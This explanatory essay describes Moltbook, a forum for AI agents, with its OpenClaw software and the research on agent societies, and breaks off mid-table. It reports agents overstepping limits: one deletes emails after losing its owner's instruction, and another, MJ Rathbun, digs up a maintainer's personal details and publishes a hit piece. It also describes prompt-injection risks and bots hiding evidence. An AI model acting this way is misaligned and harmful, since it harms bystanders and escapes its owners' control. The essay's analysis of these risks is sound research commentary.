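# The case for Moltbook as an experiment: Matt Schlicht's aims and the research on agent societies

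## Moltbook and what Matt Schlicht wanted it to be

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people may only watch. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with threads, upvotes and topic forums called submolts. Within a week it had become famous, largely for posts in which agents mused about their own consciousness, set up a religion or talked of overthrowing humanity. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bought the site in March 2026.

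People who defend Moltbook often call it an experiment, and the word covers both Schlicht's own reasons for building the site and a separate argument that researchers and commentators made later. They argued that an open network (a live platform that anyone's agent can join) is worth having because it shows how agents behave together. Schlicht did not make that argument, but his reasons shaped the site's design, which limits what anyone can learn from the data.

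### Agents and OpenClaw

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model, uses tools and takes actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers a prompt and then waits for the next one. According to Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, one early owner got a car by having their agent negotiate with several dealers over email.

That agent ran on OpenClaw, as did many of the agents on Moltbook. OpenClaw is open-source software by Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, and anyone can download and alter it. It runs on the owner's computer and receives instructions through messaging apps. Its tools let the agent read and edit files, run commands, search the web and operate a browser.

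Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced the software's changes of name through the project's version history. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, objected to the name's similarity to "Claude", and on 27 January Clawdbot became Moltbot. Three days later it became OpenClaw. Schlicht launched his site while the software was called Moltbot, hence the name "Moltbook".

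A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so OpenClaw stores notes in text files on the owner's disk, which the agent reads later. An agent can still lose instructions. An owner named Summer Yue, whose account Willison reposted, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to save room. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent started deleting emails without her agreement.

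The other part is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for things to do. This lets the agent visit Moltbook and post while its owner sleeps, instead of only when the owner sends a message.

### How an agent joins and posts

Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Moltbook spreads through a skill too, a text file that an agent reads to learn how to use the site. Willison walked through the file two days after the launch.

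The owner copies a line from the Moltbook homepage and sends it to the agent. The line contains the skill file's address and a request to follow its instructions. The agent downloads the file, along with companion files on the heartbeat and on messaging. It then registers through Moltbook's application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another, and supplies a name and a short description of what it does. According to a copy of the skill file on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw skills, the agent receives a secret key that it needs for every later request, a verification code and a claim link. The agent passes the link to its owner, the owner posts a verification message on X, and the account goes live. In another copy, on skills.cat, the owner must also confirm an email address before posting on X, in order to log in and manage the account later.

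The skill file also has the agent add Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent is supposed to fetch fresh instructions from moltbook.com, follow them and record the time. Schlicht has elsewhere given the interval as about half an hour. On a visit, the agent can use API commands to read the feed, post, comment, vote or open a new submolt. On 30 January, the homepage showed 32,912 agents, 2,364 submolts, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, or about ten registered agents for every post.

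Moltbook has no button for people to post, but Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that an owner can ask an agent to post for them. The owner can let the agent write about anything, give it a subject, or supply the exact text. The resulting post looks the same on the page as one the agent wrote unprompted. In February, Moltbook added a timed puzzle, a sum in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person can, but people can get past it by giving the puzzle to a model.

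This arrangement is dangerous because agents receive both instructions and ordinary content as text, and they do not reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that content to redirect the agent. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applies Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" to OpenClaw, because the software has access to private data, takes in material from strangers and can send messages out. Moltbook supplies a great deal of that material. The heartbeat adds another weakness, since thousands of agents fetch and follow whatever instructions moltbook.com serves them. Willison remarked that everyone had better hope the site's owner stays honest and nobody breaks in.

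### What Schlicht said he was after

Schlicht gave his fullest account of the site in a live interview with TBPN, a weekday talk show about technology. TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026) dates the interview to 2 February, five days after the launch. About ten years earlier, Schlicht had started Octane AI to make bots for Facebook Messenger. He now describes those bots as really stupid, since language models did not yet exist. The company went on to sell shopping quizzes and sales assistants to online stores.

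By his own account, Schlicht bought a small computer to run Clawdbot because everyone was talking about it, and then had to find the bot a purpose. He thought to-do lists and emails would be a waste of something so capable. He named the bot Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg, and decided that it would found Moltbook, the first social network for AI agents. He gave the *New York Times* much the same explanation, which *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeats. A post that Lexicon Labs attributes to him reads, "My bot was going to be a pioneer!" It describes the bot as its own self but also having a part of him, and says the two of them would build the network side by side. In practice, Schlicht gave the instructions and the bot wrote the code, over a weekend. Nobody used the site for the first three hours, and he messaged a friend to beg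 for a sign-up.

Schlicht asked himself what a social network designed for agents first would look like, and concluded that an agent has no use for a website with menus and buttons. Agents therefore do everything on Moltbook through the skill file and the API, and the web pages are there for human viewers.

Schlicht also wanted agents to have a place to go when off duty, which he called a "third space". The phrase echoes a sociological term for places other than home and work where people spend time, such as cafés and barber shops. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his post on X about bots spending "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing." It is doubtful that a program sitting idle between tasks has any leisure to enjoy, and Schlicht offered no argument that it does. Because of this idea, though, Moltbook has agents check in regularly and, he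 told TBPN, never suggests what they should talk about.

Schlicht expected the subjects to come from the owners instead. An agent whose owner talks to it about physics all day would lean toward physics when it posts, and a cryptocurrency trader's agent would lean toward cryptocurrency. One of the hosts had searched the site and found that the agents wrote mostly about being AI agents, and that hardly any had joined just to talk about cars or politics. Schlicht replied that the choice was entirely up to the agent. That may well be true of the instructions, but it does not explain why agents with such different owners pick the same few themes. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, gave Huamani a more convincing explanation. The models have learned from Reddit threads and from science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write a Reddit comment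 full of AI tropes.

Asked where he wanted to take the site, Schlicht described a parallel universe in which every person has a paired digital bot. The bot would work for its person, then go off to vent and hang out with other bots, much as people scroll through TikTok after work. President Trump's bot would be hugely popular from the start, he said, while an unknown person's bot could become a star and make its owner one too. The claim link is a simple form of this pairing, tying one agent to one account on X. Schlicht attributed the site's early growth to this link with X, because people saw others signing up.

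Much of the interview is about entertainment. Schlicht had long imagined a game like *World of Warcraft* in which the player talks to an AI character that doesn't always listen, and wakes up to find that surprising things have happened. He called Moltbook the most dumbed-down version of that. He compared it to Tamagotchi, the 1990s electronic pet, and to the television show *Survivor*, with the bots on a huge island and somebody having to put the cameras in the right spots. He wanted AI "producers" to find the most interesting threads for human viewers, who would then spread them on X, TikTok and YouTube. He also saw a business advantage, because a new social network usually dies when its first members get bored and leave, whereas agents keep posting. But posts chosen to entertain are a poor sample of the site, and anyone who knew Moltbook only from what people shared on X had seen its funniest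 and most alarming posts.

Schlicht's most conventional plan was to give each agent a central identity that it could use to sign in to other sites, as people do with a Facebook account. Companies would build on Moltbook and draw on its audience. He said that making money was not currently his main focus, but he also said that investors were calling nonstop and that he was looking to expand the team, and he invited startups to build companies on the platform. Lichtenberg raises a more cynical possibility, that Moltbook was a good advertisement for AI agents, which Octane AI sells. That motive is compatible with Schlicht's stated plans, and nothing he told TBPN rules it out.

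### Human influence, and the missing research aim

Some of those investors asked Schlicht how he would stop people from influencing what their bots did. He thought the question was stupid. Anyone could start a million bots in a simulation with no people in it, he said, and it would be "the most boring thing ever". He was interested in bots that came to Moltbook after weeks or months of use, during which their owners had unintentionally given them something of a personality. Such a bot would mostly, but not always, do as it was told. One host suggested that an owner might send in an agent to play a role, such as a friendly wizard. Schlicht said no, because the drama came from finding out what a bot would be when nobody had told it what to be.

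Schlicht was just as relaxed about particular cases. Early on, an agent opened a submolt for reporting bugs in Moltbook and filed one, and other agents followed. When a command failed, an agent could post the exact error, and Schlicht's side could then fix the fault quickly. The submolt is a good candidate for emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern in a group of agents that no one designed and that does not appear when one agent is tested alone. To judge whether it was emergent, a researcher would most want to know whether an owner had prompted the first post. Schlicht said that maybe a person had and maybe not: "I don't really care." He added that it was great either way. That is a sensible view for someone running a website, but it meant he saw no need to record whether the post had been prompted.

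Schlicht doesn't state a research aim in the interview, in his remarks to the *Times* or in the X posts that reporters quote. When one of the interview's hosts asked whether Moltbook was a business, an experiment or an art piece, he answered by talking about the parallel universe. He does say that he is constantly experimenting, but he means trying out things to build. Other people called Moltbook an experiment. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Octane AI on the sale to Meta, described it as an experimental "third space", adding "experimental" to Schlicht's own phrase. Researchers and commentators made the scientific case for the site, and that case can't rely on Schlicht's statements for support.

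One of the hosts also raised privacy, observing that an agent that has been doing someone's taxes knows that person's income and might mention it in a post. Schlicht called the matter super important and said he was working on it. He proposed a protective layer that would check each post before it appeared, like the moderation other social networks apply to text and video. He also thought that bots were by now mostly smart enough not to leak such things on their own. TBPN Digest notes that he had not yet built the layer. On the day of the interview, the security firm Wiz reported that Moltbook's database, including private messages, had been open to outsiders. Checking outgoing posts would not have secured the database. It would also do little about prompt injection, where the harm comes from what an agent reads, unless it also caught hostile instructions.

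### What became of the aims

Steinberger left first, announcing on 15 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and planned to hand OpenClaw to a new independent foundation, as Willison recorded that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents, which would interact with one another to do useful things for people.

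Meta announced the purchase of Moltbook on 10 March, less than six weeks after the launch, but did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. In its official statement, Meta spoke of new ways for agents to work for people and businesses (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). A spokesperson singled out the founders' "always-on directory" of agents (Ars Technica, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network*, 2026). Meta's Vishal Shah gave the plainest explanation in a post, writing that Schlicht's team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" (quoted in The Decoder, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*).

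So the identity service was the part of Schlicht's plan that found a buyer. Meta's reported remarks are about agents at work and don't mention the off-duty bots, the *Survivor* island or any scientific use. Moltbook was limited even as a registry. The claim link ties an agent's account to a person's account once, at sign-up, and doesn't establish who writes any given post. Most accounts lacked even that link. On 6 June 2026 the site's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, about one in fourteen, had a verified owner. Outsiders had disputed the site's user numbers since its first week.

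When Meta bought Moltbook, it said existing users could stay temporarily. Moltbook was still online under Meta's ownership in late 2026, but there is no reliable public report of how many agents were using it by then or what Meta had done with the registry.

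## The argument for watching agents on an open network

People who had no part in building Moltbook made the scientific case for it. Most of them hoped to see emergent behaviour, meaning group patterns that nobody designed and that tests of a single agent miss. De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, defines it slightly more loosely as patterns that arise from interaction itself, without explicit programming. Both definitions are harder to apply than they look, as Moltbook's most famous example shows.

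### The lobster religion

Crustafarianism, or the Molt Church, appeared within days of the launch. The agent Memeothy founded it, and the first 64 agents to join became its Prophets, with the right to add verses to its scripture. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* lists five tenets, including "Memory is sacred" and "The heartbeat is prayer". The second presumably refers to the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent. Memeothy's owner, who goes by rk, said the agent had started the religion "while I slept".

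The religion counts as emergent only if nobody designed it, and rk's word is not enough to establish that. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file, SOUL.md, where an owner can write anything, including the outline of a religion. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, Cohney (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, judged from the religion's structure and rapid spread that people had probably intervened a good deal. The blogger Scott Alexander was also doubtful. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, an account of the site's first weekend, he observed that nearly every other project there died almost at once. Because this one lasted three days and drew dozens of members or more, he suspected that a person was steering it or that the agent had a standing instruction to keep working on it. To rule that out, a researcher would need the founding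 agent's SOUL.md and its owner's messages, and ideally the same for the agents that joined.

The religion also has to be something that a test of one agent would miss. Mystical writing alone doesn't qualify, because Anthropic had already reported that two copies of Claude, left to talk about whatever they liked, drift into talk of cosmic bliss. The existence of 64 Prophets proves little, because no group pattern can appear in a single agent. A fairer check would be to show an agent, by itself, an invitation to join a lobster church and write a verse. If agents tested this way nearly always accept, the congregation is one habit repeated 64 times and could have been predicted from a single agent. If they decline alone but join once they see others joining, the pattern belongs to the group. Without that check and the owners' files, the Molt Church is only a possible case of emergent behaviour.

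### Five premises

Moltbook's supporters made their argument in pieces, in newsletters, blog posts and remarks on X. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Agents that belong to different people will meet online in large numbers, whatever happens to Moltbook.
2. Nobody can work out how they will behave together from tests of one agent or from small simulations.
3. An open network adds scale, variety and real stakes.
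4. What agents do there tells us something about agents elsewhere.
5. The knowledge is worth the risk to owners and to outsiders.

Few of the supporters defend all five, and some of the best objections come from the supporters themselves.

### Will agents meet anyway?

In his first Astral Codex Ten post about Moltbook, Alexander wrote that as agents become more common, they will need to talk to each other for practical reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *Import AI 443* that large parts of the internet will come to feel like Moltbook, full of agents in conversations that people can't follow. He expects people to send in their own agents as translators and to have to work hard to keep those agents loyal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out in *Worse Together* that several people's agents can already add dishes to the same DoorDash group order or queue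 up changes to the same codebase.

None of this requires a public forum, though. Alexander himself said that the natural place for agents on a shared project is something like a private Slack channel. He also wondered what agents that mostly run on the same model could teach each other. They might pick up different tricks from their owners' projects, but he wasn't sure this happens often enough to matter. So agents will probably meet, but they seem more likely to negotiate over a calendar or a budget than to trade posts about consciousness.

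### What tests of one agent miss

Researchers had put language models together in groups well before Moltbook. Platformer recalls Smallville, a 2023 project in which researchers from Stanford and Google had 25 agents play the residents of a small virtual town. The researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and without further prompting the agents organised it, spread invitations and asked each other on dates. De Mooy cites a party like this as emergent coordination and says that nobody had told the agents to create a social event, which is not true of Smallville. The researchers there knew exactly what they had told the agents, which is a good argument for simulations.

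A year later, a pseudonymous researcher, janus, ran Act I, in which bots talked with people and with each other. The bots once tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to hide the evidence. Platformer concludes that Moltbook largely confirmed what such projects had already found. This is a serious objection, because if a few bots in a chat room produce rebellion and cosmic musing, an experiment with thousands of agents isn't needed to show it.

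The better reply concerns what groups of agents do with a job rather than what they talk about. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to one agent and to a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so it must treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average comes to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

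Teams of agents chose worse than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. But on a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. No one could have predicted these results by testing the model alone or by testing a team on only one task.

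*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related experiment that separates whether agents notice a change, whether they act on it, and how they spread their actions across limited resources. Agents reacted sensibly to news that a service had recovered, but the group still divided itself badly across the available capacity.

These results make the second premise convincing as it applies to single agents. Small simulations produced the results, so they don't show that such simulations are useless.

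### What an open network adds

Clark called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo". The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was useless as transport but showed that powered flight worked, and Clark thought Moltbook showed that agents could gather at scale. Earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands, along with what he called "the messiness of the real world". He asked what would happen once such agents had a currency to trade in, or could pay people to do tasks for them. One agent was already offering others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product, and at least one seems to have collected the money.

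Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, wrote on X that nobody had ever seen so many agents, 150,000 at the time, connected through "a global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad". A scratchpad is a store of text that any agent can read and add to. Because the text persists, an agent that arrives in March can act on what another wrote in January, even if the two never exchange a message. Karpathy thought the knock-on effects were very hard to predict and said they might include text that spreads between agents like a virus.

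Karpathy called Moltbook the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently, but Platformer reported that the screenshots he quoted were fake. He later agreed that the site was a dumpster fire and that he was maybe overhyping what was there that day, but he stood by his claims about large networks of agents in principle. That position is reasonable, but it means Moltbook illustrates his argument while providing little evidence for it.

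Scale is also less unusual than it was. Paliskara and colleagues note that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Those agents all worked for one company towards one goal, whereas Moltbook's agents had thousands of different owners.

How much variety the owners supplied is debatable, because most of the agents ran on Claude. Alexander found one good example in AI-Noon, an agent whose Indonesian owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On Moltbook it took on the manner of a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, picked up from it the distinction between *ikhlas* and *riya*, roughly sincerity and showing off, and began applying it to other agents' posts. An experimenter probably would not have thought to script that. But Alexander's explanation makes the exchange less impressive. Eudaemon_0's owner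 had built a messaging app for agents, and Alexander guessed that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in the model's context, which made it bring them up repeatedly.

### Real causes and real effects

Moltbook can teach us about agents elsewhere only if its posts are related to what agents do there. Ethan Mollick suggests that the posts may mostly be responses to one another, writing in a post that Dataconomy quotes that Moltbook "is creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs". An agent that reads a feed full of robot uprisings will continue the story, regardless of what it does in its usual tasks.

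Alexander accepts that much of what the agents post is role-play, but doubts that this is reason enough to dismiss it. He imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and takes over the town, by which point it hardly matters whether he is pretending. Alexander therefore leaves the question of consciousness to philosophers and asks whether a post has real causes and real effects.

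Suppose an agent posts that it hates its life because its owner is making it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site. The post has a real cause if the agent is in fact working on such a site and is more likely to complain when the job is going badly, for example because the code is full of bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. Suppose the next day the owner tells the agent to make money with either another cryptocurrency site or an online shop. If agents that complained tend to pick the shop, there is a real effect too. Alexander says that "annoyed" is then a natural summary of the agent's state, whether or not it feels anything. Readers of the post would have learned something true and useful about how the agent will behave.

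Moltbook shows only the agent's complaint. A researcher needs the owner's record of the job to check what caused it. Measuring its effect means comparing the agent's later choices with those of similar agents that had no such trouble. The agent also needs some way to retain the grievance until the next day, such as a note in its files.

Alexander could check some of the posts, with mixed results. His own agent's comment drew on files it was actually debugging for him. Another agent thanked a poster for a method that had stopped it from spending weeks debating software design, but the software it ran on was only a few weeks old, and Alexander concluded that it had made the story up. Posts that had an effect were even rarer. One agent proposed a strike for 1 March, and two others offered to join.

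His verdict, when the site was four days old, was "not too real yet", because the agents couldn't sustain long projects. The leading model on the site succeeded about half the time at programming tasks that take a person four hours. He thought this was enough for agents to start a religion but not to keep it going. He expected this to change, since the length of tasks that models could handle was doubling about every five months. Cohney finds the activity "humming beneath the surface" more interesting than the most viral posts, which are the most likely to be human-driven.

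### Who bears the risk?

Alexander hoped the AI companies would not shut all this down. If agents are going to act strangely, he wrote, he would like to see it while they are still "silly lobster-Redditors" that people can easily switch off. This is the strongest argument for Moltbook, but it assumes that the strange behavior will continue to do little harm.

The obvious danger for owners is prompt injection, and many make it worse by turning off a safeguard. Cohney explains that agents normally ask permission before running a command, but many owners disable this because it is so slow. Memory adds a subtler danger. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Platformer, warn that an attacker can split a hostile instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which the agent saves in its notes at different times. The damage happens later, when the agent combines them. Owners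 can at least choose to accept such risks, but other people get no choice.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to its code. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how the agent then looked into his past work, searched the internet for personal information, and published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. Shambaugh points out that no company could have stopped it, because such agents run on free software on people's own computers.

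The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh prints the explanation in a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, and when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the complaints came in, the operator told it to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the article appeared. Its SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but contained no instruction to be malicious.

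Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote the piece posing as an AI. A careful investigator could hardly be more certain with the public record, the personality file and a statement from the operator. The attack took place outside Moltbook and has only a weak connection to the site. The agent had spent some time there early on, and the operator didn't know when a couple of the more combative lines had entered its file. The case can't show that Moltbook makes agents hostile, but it does show that an experiment on the open internet can affect someone who never agreed to take part.

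### Would simulations do instead?

A closed simulation would have spared Shambaugh. Schlicht thought simulations without people would be boring, but that is no reason for a researcher to reject them. The two studies of agent teams show how much such simulations can explain.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a transcript of every run, so they could investigate why their teams built more dangerous programs than single agents did. They used a model to mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on safety. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the difference to about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Each coder had looked after its own module, leaving no one responsible for the patients' safety. The researchers then tried letting the coders chat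 or review each other's work, which did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for safety, with power to alter any file, raised the score by 26 points, and adding a written safety document brought the gain to 32. The explanation fits the news recommender less well, and all the models came from Anthropic, but the researchers still learned far more than anyone could by reading the teams' messages.

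Paliskara and colleagues came closer to Moltbook's situation by giving each user a separate agent, and compared these groups with a single coordinator that served everyone. When researchers' agents had to share a limited computing budget, groups running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents were also less likely to act in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% in groups of sixteen.

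Their group food orders best show what an experiment can add, because the researchers could rerun them with one rule changed, which nobody can do with a week of Moltbook. One user might ask for just a side dish, and the group would order something else. An observer would probably conclude that the other agents had ignored the request. In nearly every case someone had sent it to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before the message reached it. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 groups honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in unchanged reruns.

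Simulations contain only what their designers put in. The largest group in either study had 52 agents, and none of them had an owner trying to get rich. On Moltbook, an agent that declared itself king received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site, and a cryptocurrency named after it soon appeared. The episode showed what people will do with agents when there is money in it, which would be useful to someone designing a simulation. Alexander dismissed it as boring because he thought a person had surely arranged it and it revealed nothing about AI. Paliskara and colleagues admit a similar limit to their remedies. A team lead helps in some of their tests, but networks that arise on their own may not have one.

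An open network is most useful for finding behavior that nobody thought to test, while a simulation is most useful for finding out why it happens. That is a good reason to study an existing network, as De Mooy proposes for Moltbook. It is a much weaker reason to open a new one, or to connect an agent with access to anything private, because every new agent adds some risk, while reading the public posts adds almost none.

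## How much of the posting was the agents' own

People who call a Moltbook post autonomous can mean at least four things: that no person wrote it, that no person asked for it, that no person chose its subject, or that no person shaped the agent's character. A post can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another.

| Kind of post | Did a person write it? | Ask for it? | Choose the subject? | Shape the agent's character? |
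|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts by hand, posing as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No agent involved |
| An owner orders a post on a set subject | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An owner tells the agent to go and post something | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| A scheduled post advertises a coin, on standing orders | No | Not that time | Yes | Yes |
| A scheduled post on a subject the agent picked | No | No | No | Usually |

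In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher at the security company describes posing as an agent. Daily Dot reported on an X user who showed how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". An agent called S1nth seems to have had less direction. It wrote that its owner had told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled on his phone, in a post reprinted in Lewis (2026), *Autoreflection*. If that is true, the owner asked for the post but let the agent decide what to write.

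The site also had some influence on what the agents posted about. Schlicht told TBPN that Moltbook never suggested subjects, but the skill file included prompts such as "share something you helped your human with today".

Humans have shaped the character of almost every agent. Even if an owner writes nothing in SOUL.md, the agent starts from OpenClaw's template, which includes the line "You're becoming someone", and a company has already trained the model. The other three tests are more useful, but a reader can't apply any of them from the post alone.

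### Accounts, agents and owners

Moltbook's agent totals count registrations, so they don't measure how much of the posting was the agents' own. On 2 February the site displayed about 1.6 million agents. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the posts that day and found that only 20,894 agents, or 1.3%, had ever posted. The number of active agents grew later. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 agents, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, put the number of active agents at about 185,000. Both figures are far below the nearly 2.9 million shown on the site's counter in June.

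Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, found that Moltbook didn't limit how fast one person could create accounts. Neowin reported that Nagli created more than 400,000 in his test. If those accounts stayed in the total, they made up over a quarter of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook was then advertising.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reported that those 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots. That is a fair description of the registrations but a poor one of the posting, because most of the agents in these fleets seem to have stayed silent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li 2026), a study of the site's first two weeks, found that 55,932 agents had posted or commented by 10 February. It identified 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner.

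Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook's database was open to anyone. The site used Supabase, a hosted database service, and its web page code contained a database key. Supabase's design allows this, provided the customer sets rules about who may read or change each table. Moltbook had not set them, so anyone with the key could read and alter everything. The database held the secret keys of all the registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of these conversations, agents had given each other working keys to OpenAI accounts.

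An outsider with an agent's secret key could post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was in place by 01:00 the next day. Wiz describes no forgeries apart from its own test, but nobody can be sure who wrote a post made before the last repair.

Owners could still write posts themselves after the database was closed, because an owner has their agent's key and can use it to send Moltbook any text. When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site had no way to tell whether such a message came from a model or a person.

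### Viral posts with people behind them

Several of the most famous posts trace back to people. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that he connected two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that doesn't exist. One of the marketers owned the bot that suggested agents should create their own language, according to Reason (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that an investigation by *MIT Technology Review* also concluded that people had made viral posts on the site.

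These cases are weak evidence about ordinary posts because, as Cohney noted, viral posts are the most likely to be human-driven. Stewart told Fortune that the site was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

Even when an agent's post suits its owner's business, the owner may not have written it. Eudaemon_0, whose owner built a messaging app, argued in one of its first posts that the most interesting agent conversations are the ones nobody sees. But Lewis counted 6,224 comments from Eudaemon_0 in eleven days, including two of over 700 characters each that arrived less than a millisecond apart. No person typed those two as they were posted. Software probably wrote them, though their subjects were close to the owner's business.

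### Li's timing test

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to separate the agents' own posting from human-directed posting across the whole site by looking at when agents posted. An agent left to its heartbeat timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner will prompt it at irregular times.

Li measured the unevenness of an agent's posting with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 3.8, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.1 hours would have an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so its coefficient would be about 0.03. Gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 5.8 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 3.6, so the coefficient is about 0.90.

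Li called agents with a coefficient below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1.0 human-influenced, and those in between mixed. The second agent in the example would count as mixed if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of gaps, four, as it is here. The other common formula divides by three, which gives a coefficient of 1.04 and would make the same agent human-influenced.

The calculation used only posts, because agents often comment in reaction to something. It also left out the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts, which was too few to classify them. Of the remaining 9,838 agents, 15.3% were autonomous, 29.9% mixed and 54.8% human-influenced. The often-repeated 15.3% therefore refers to 1,510 agents, or 2.7% of all those in the data.

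### What the shutdown can prove

Li had no posts whose origin was known, so could not check the labels directly. The main check came from an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline after the database leak and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the site came back on 3 February, 87.7% of the agents that posted were ones with irregular timing. Li took this as proof that the method picks out agents that depend on people.

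This check is much weaker than it looks. Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for agents overall, but the overall figure in the latest version of the paper is 54.8%. The lower number fits an earlier version, which used less data. Li also explains the return in two incompatible ways, writing in one passage that irregular agents came back first because people had to reconnect them, and in another that regular agents made up 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February because they needed no reconnecting and resumed before the human operators did.

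The outage also distorts the measure. If an agent posted exactly every four hours but had one gap of 44 hours, which is how long Li says the site was down, along with twenty normal gaps, its coefficient would be about 1.4 and it would be labelled human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but no correction for the shutdown. Agents that were active before the shutdown and came back promptly would be especially likely to have such a gap, so this distortion could account for a good part of the 87.7%.

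Even the length of the outage is uncertain. The paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, and Li's data include 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

### Where the viral themes began

Li then searched for the first appearance of each of six famous themes, looked up the timing of posts by the agent behind it, and compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

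| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Fall in its share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
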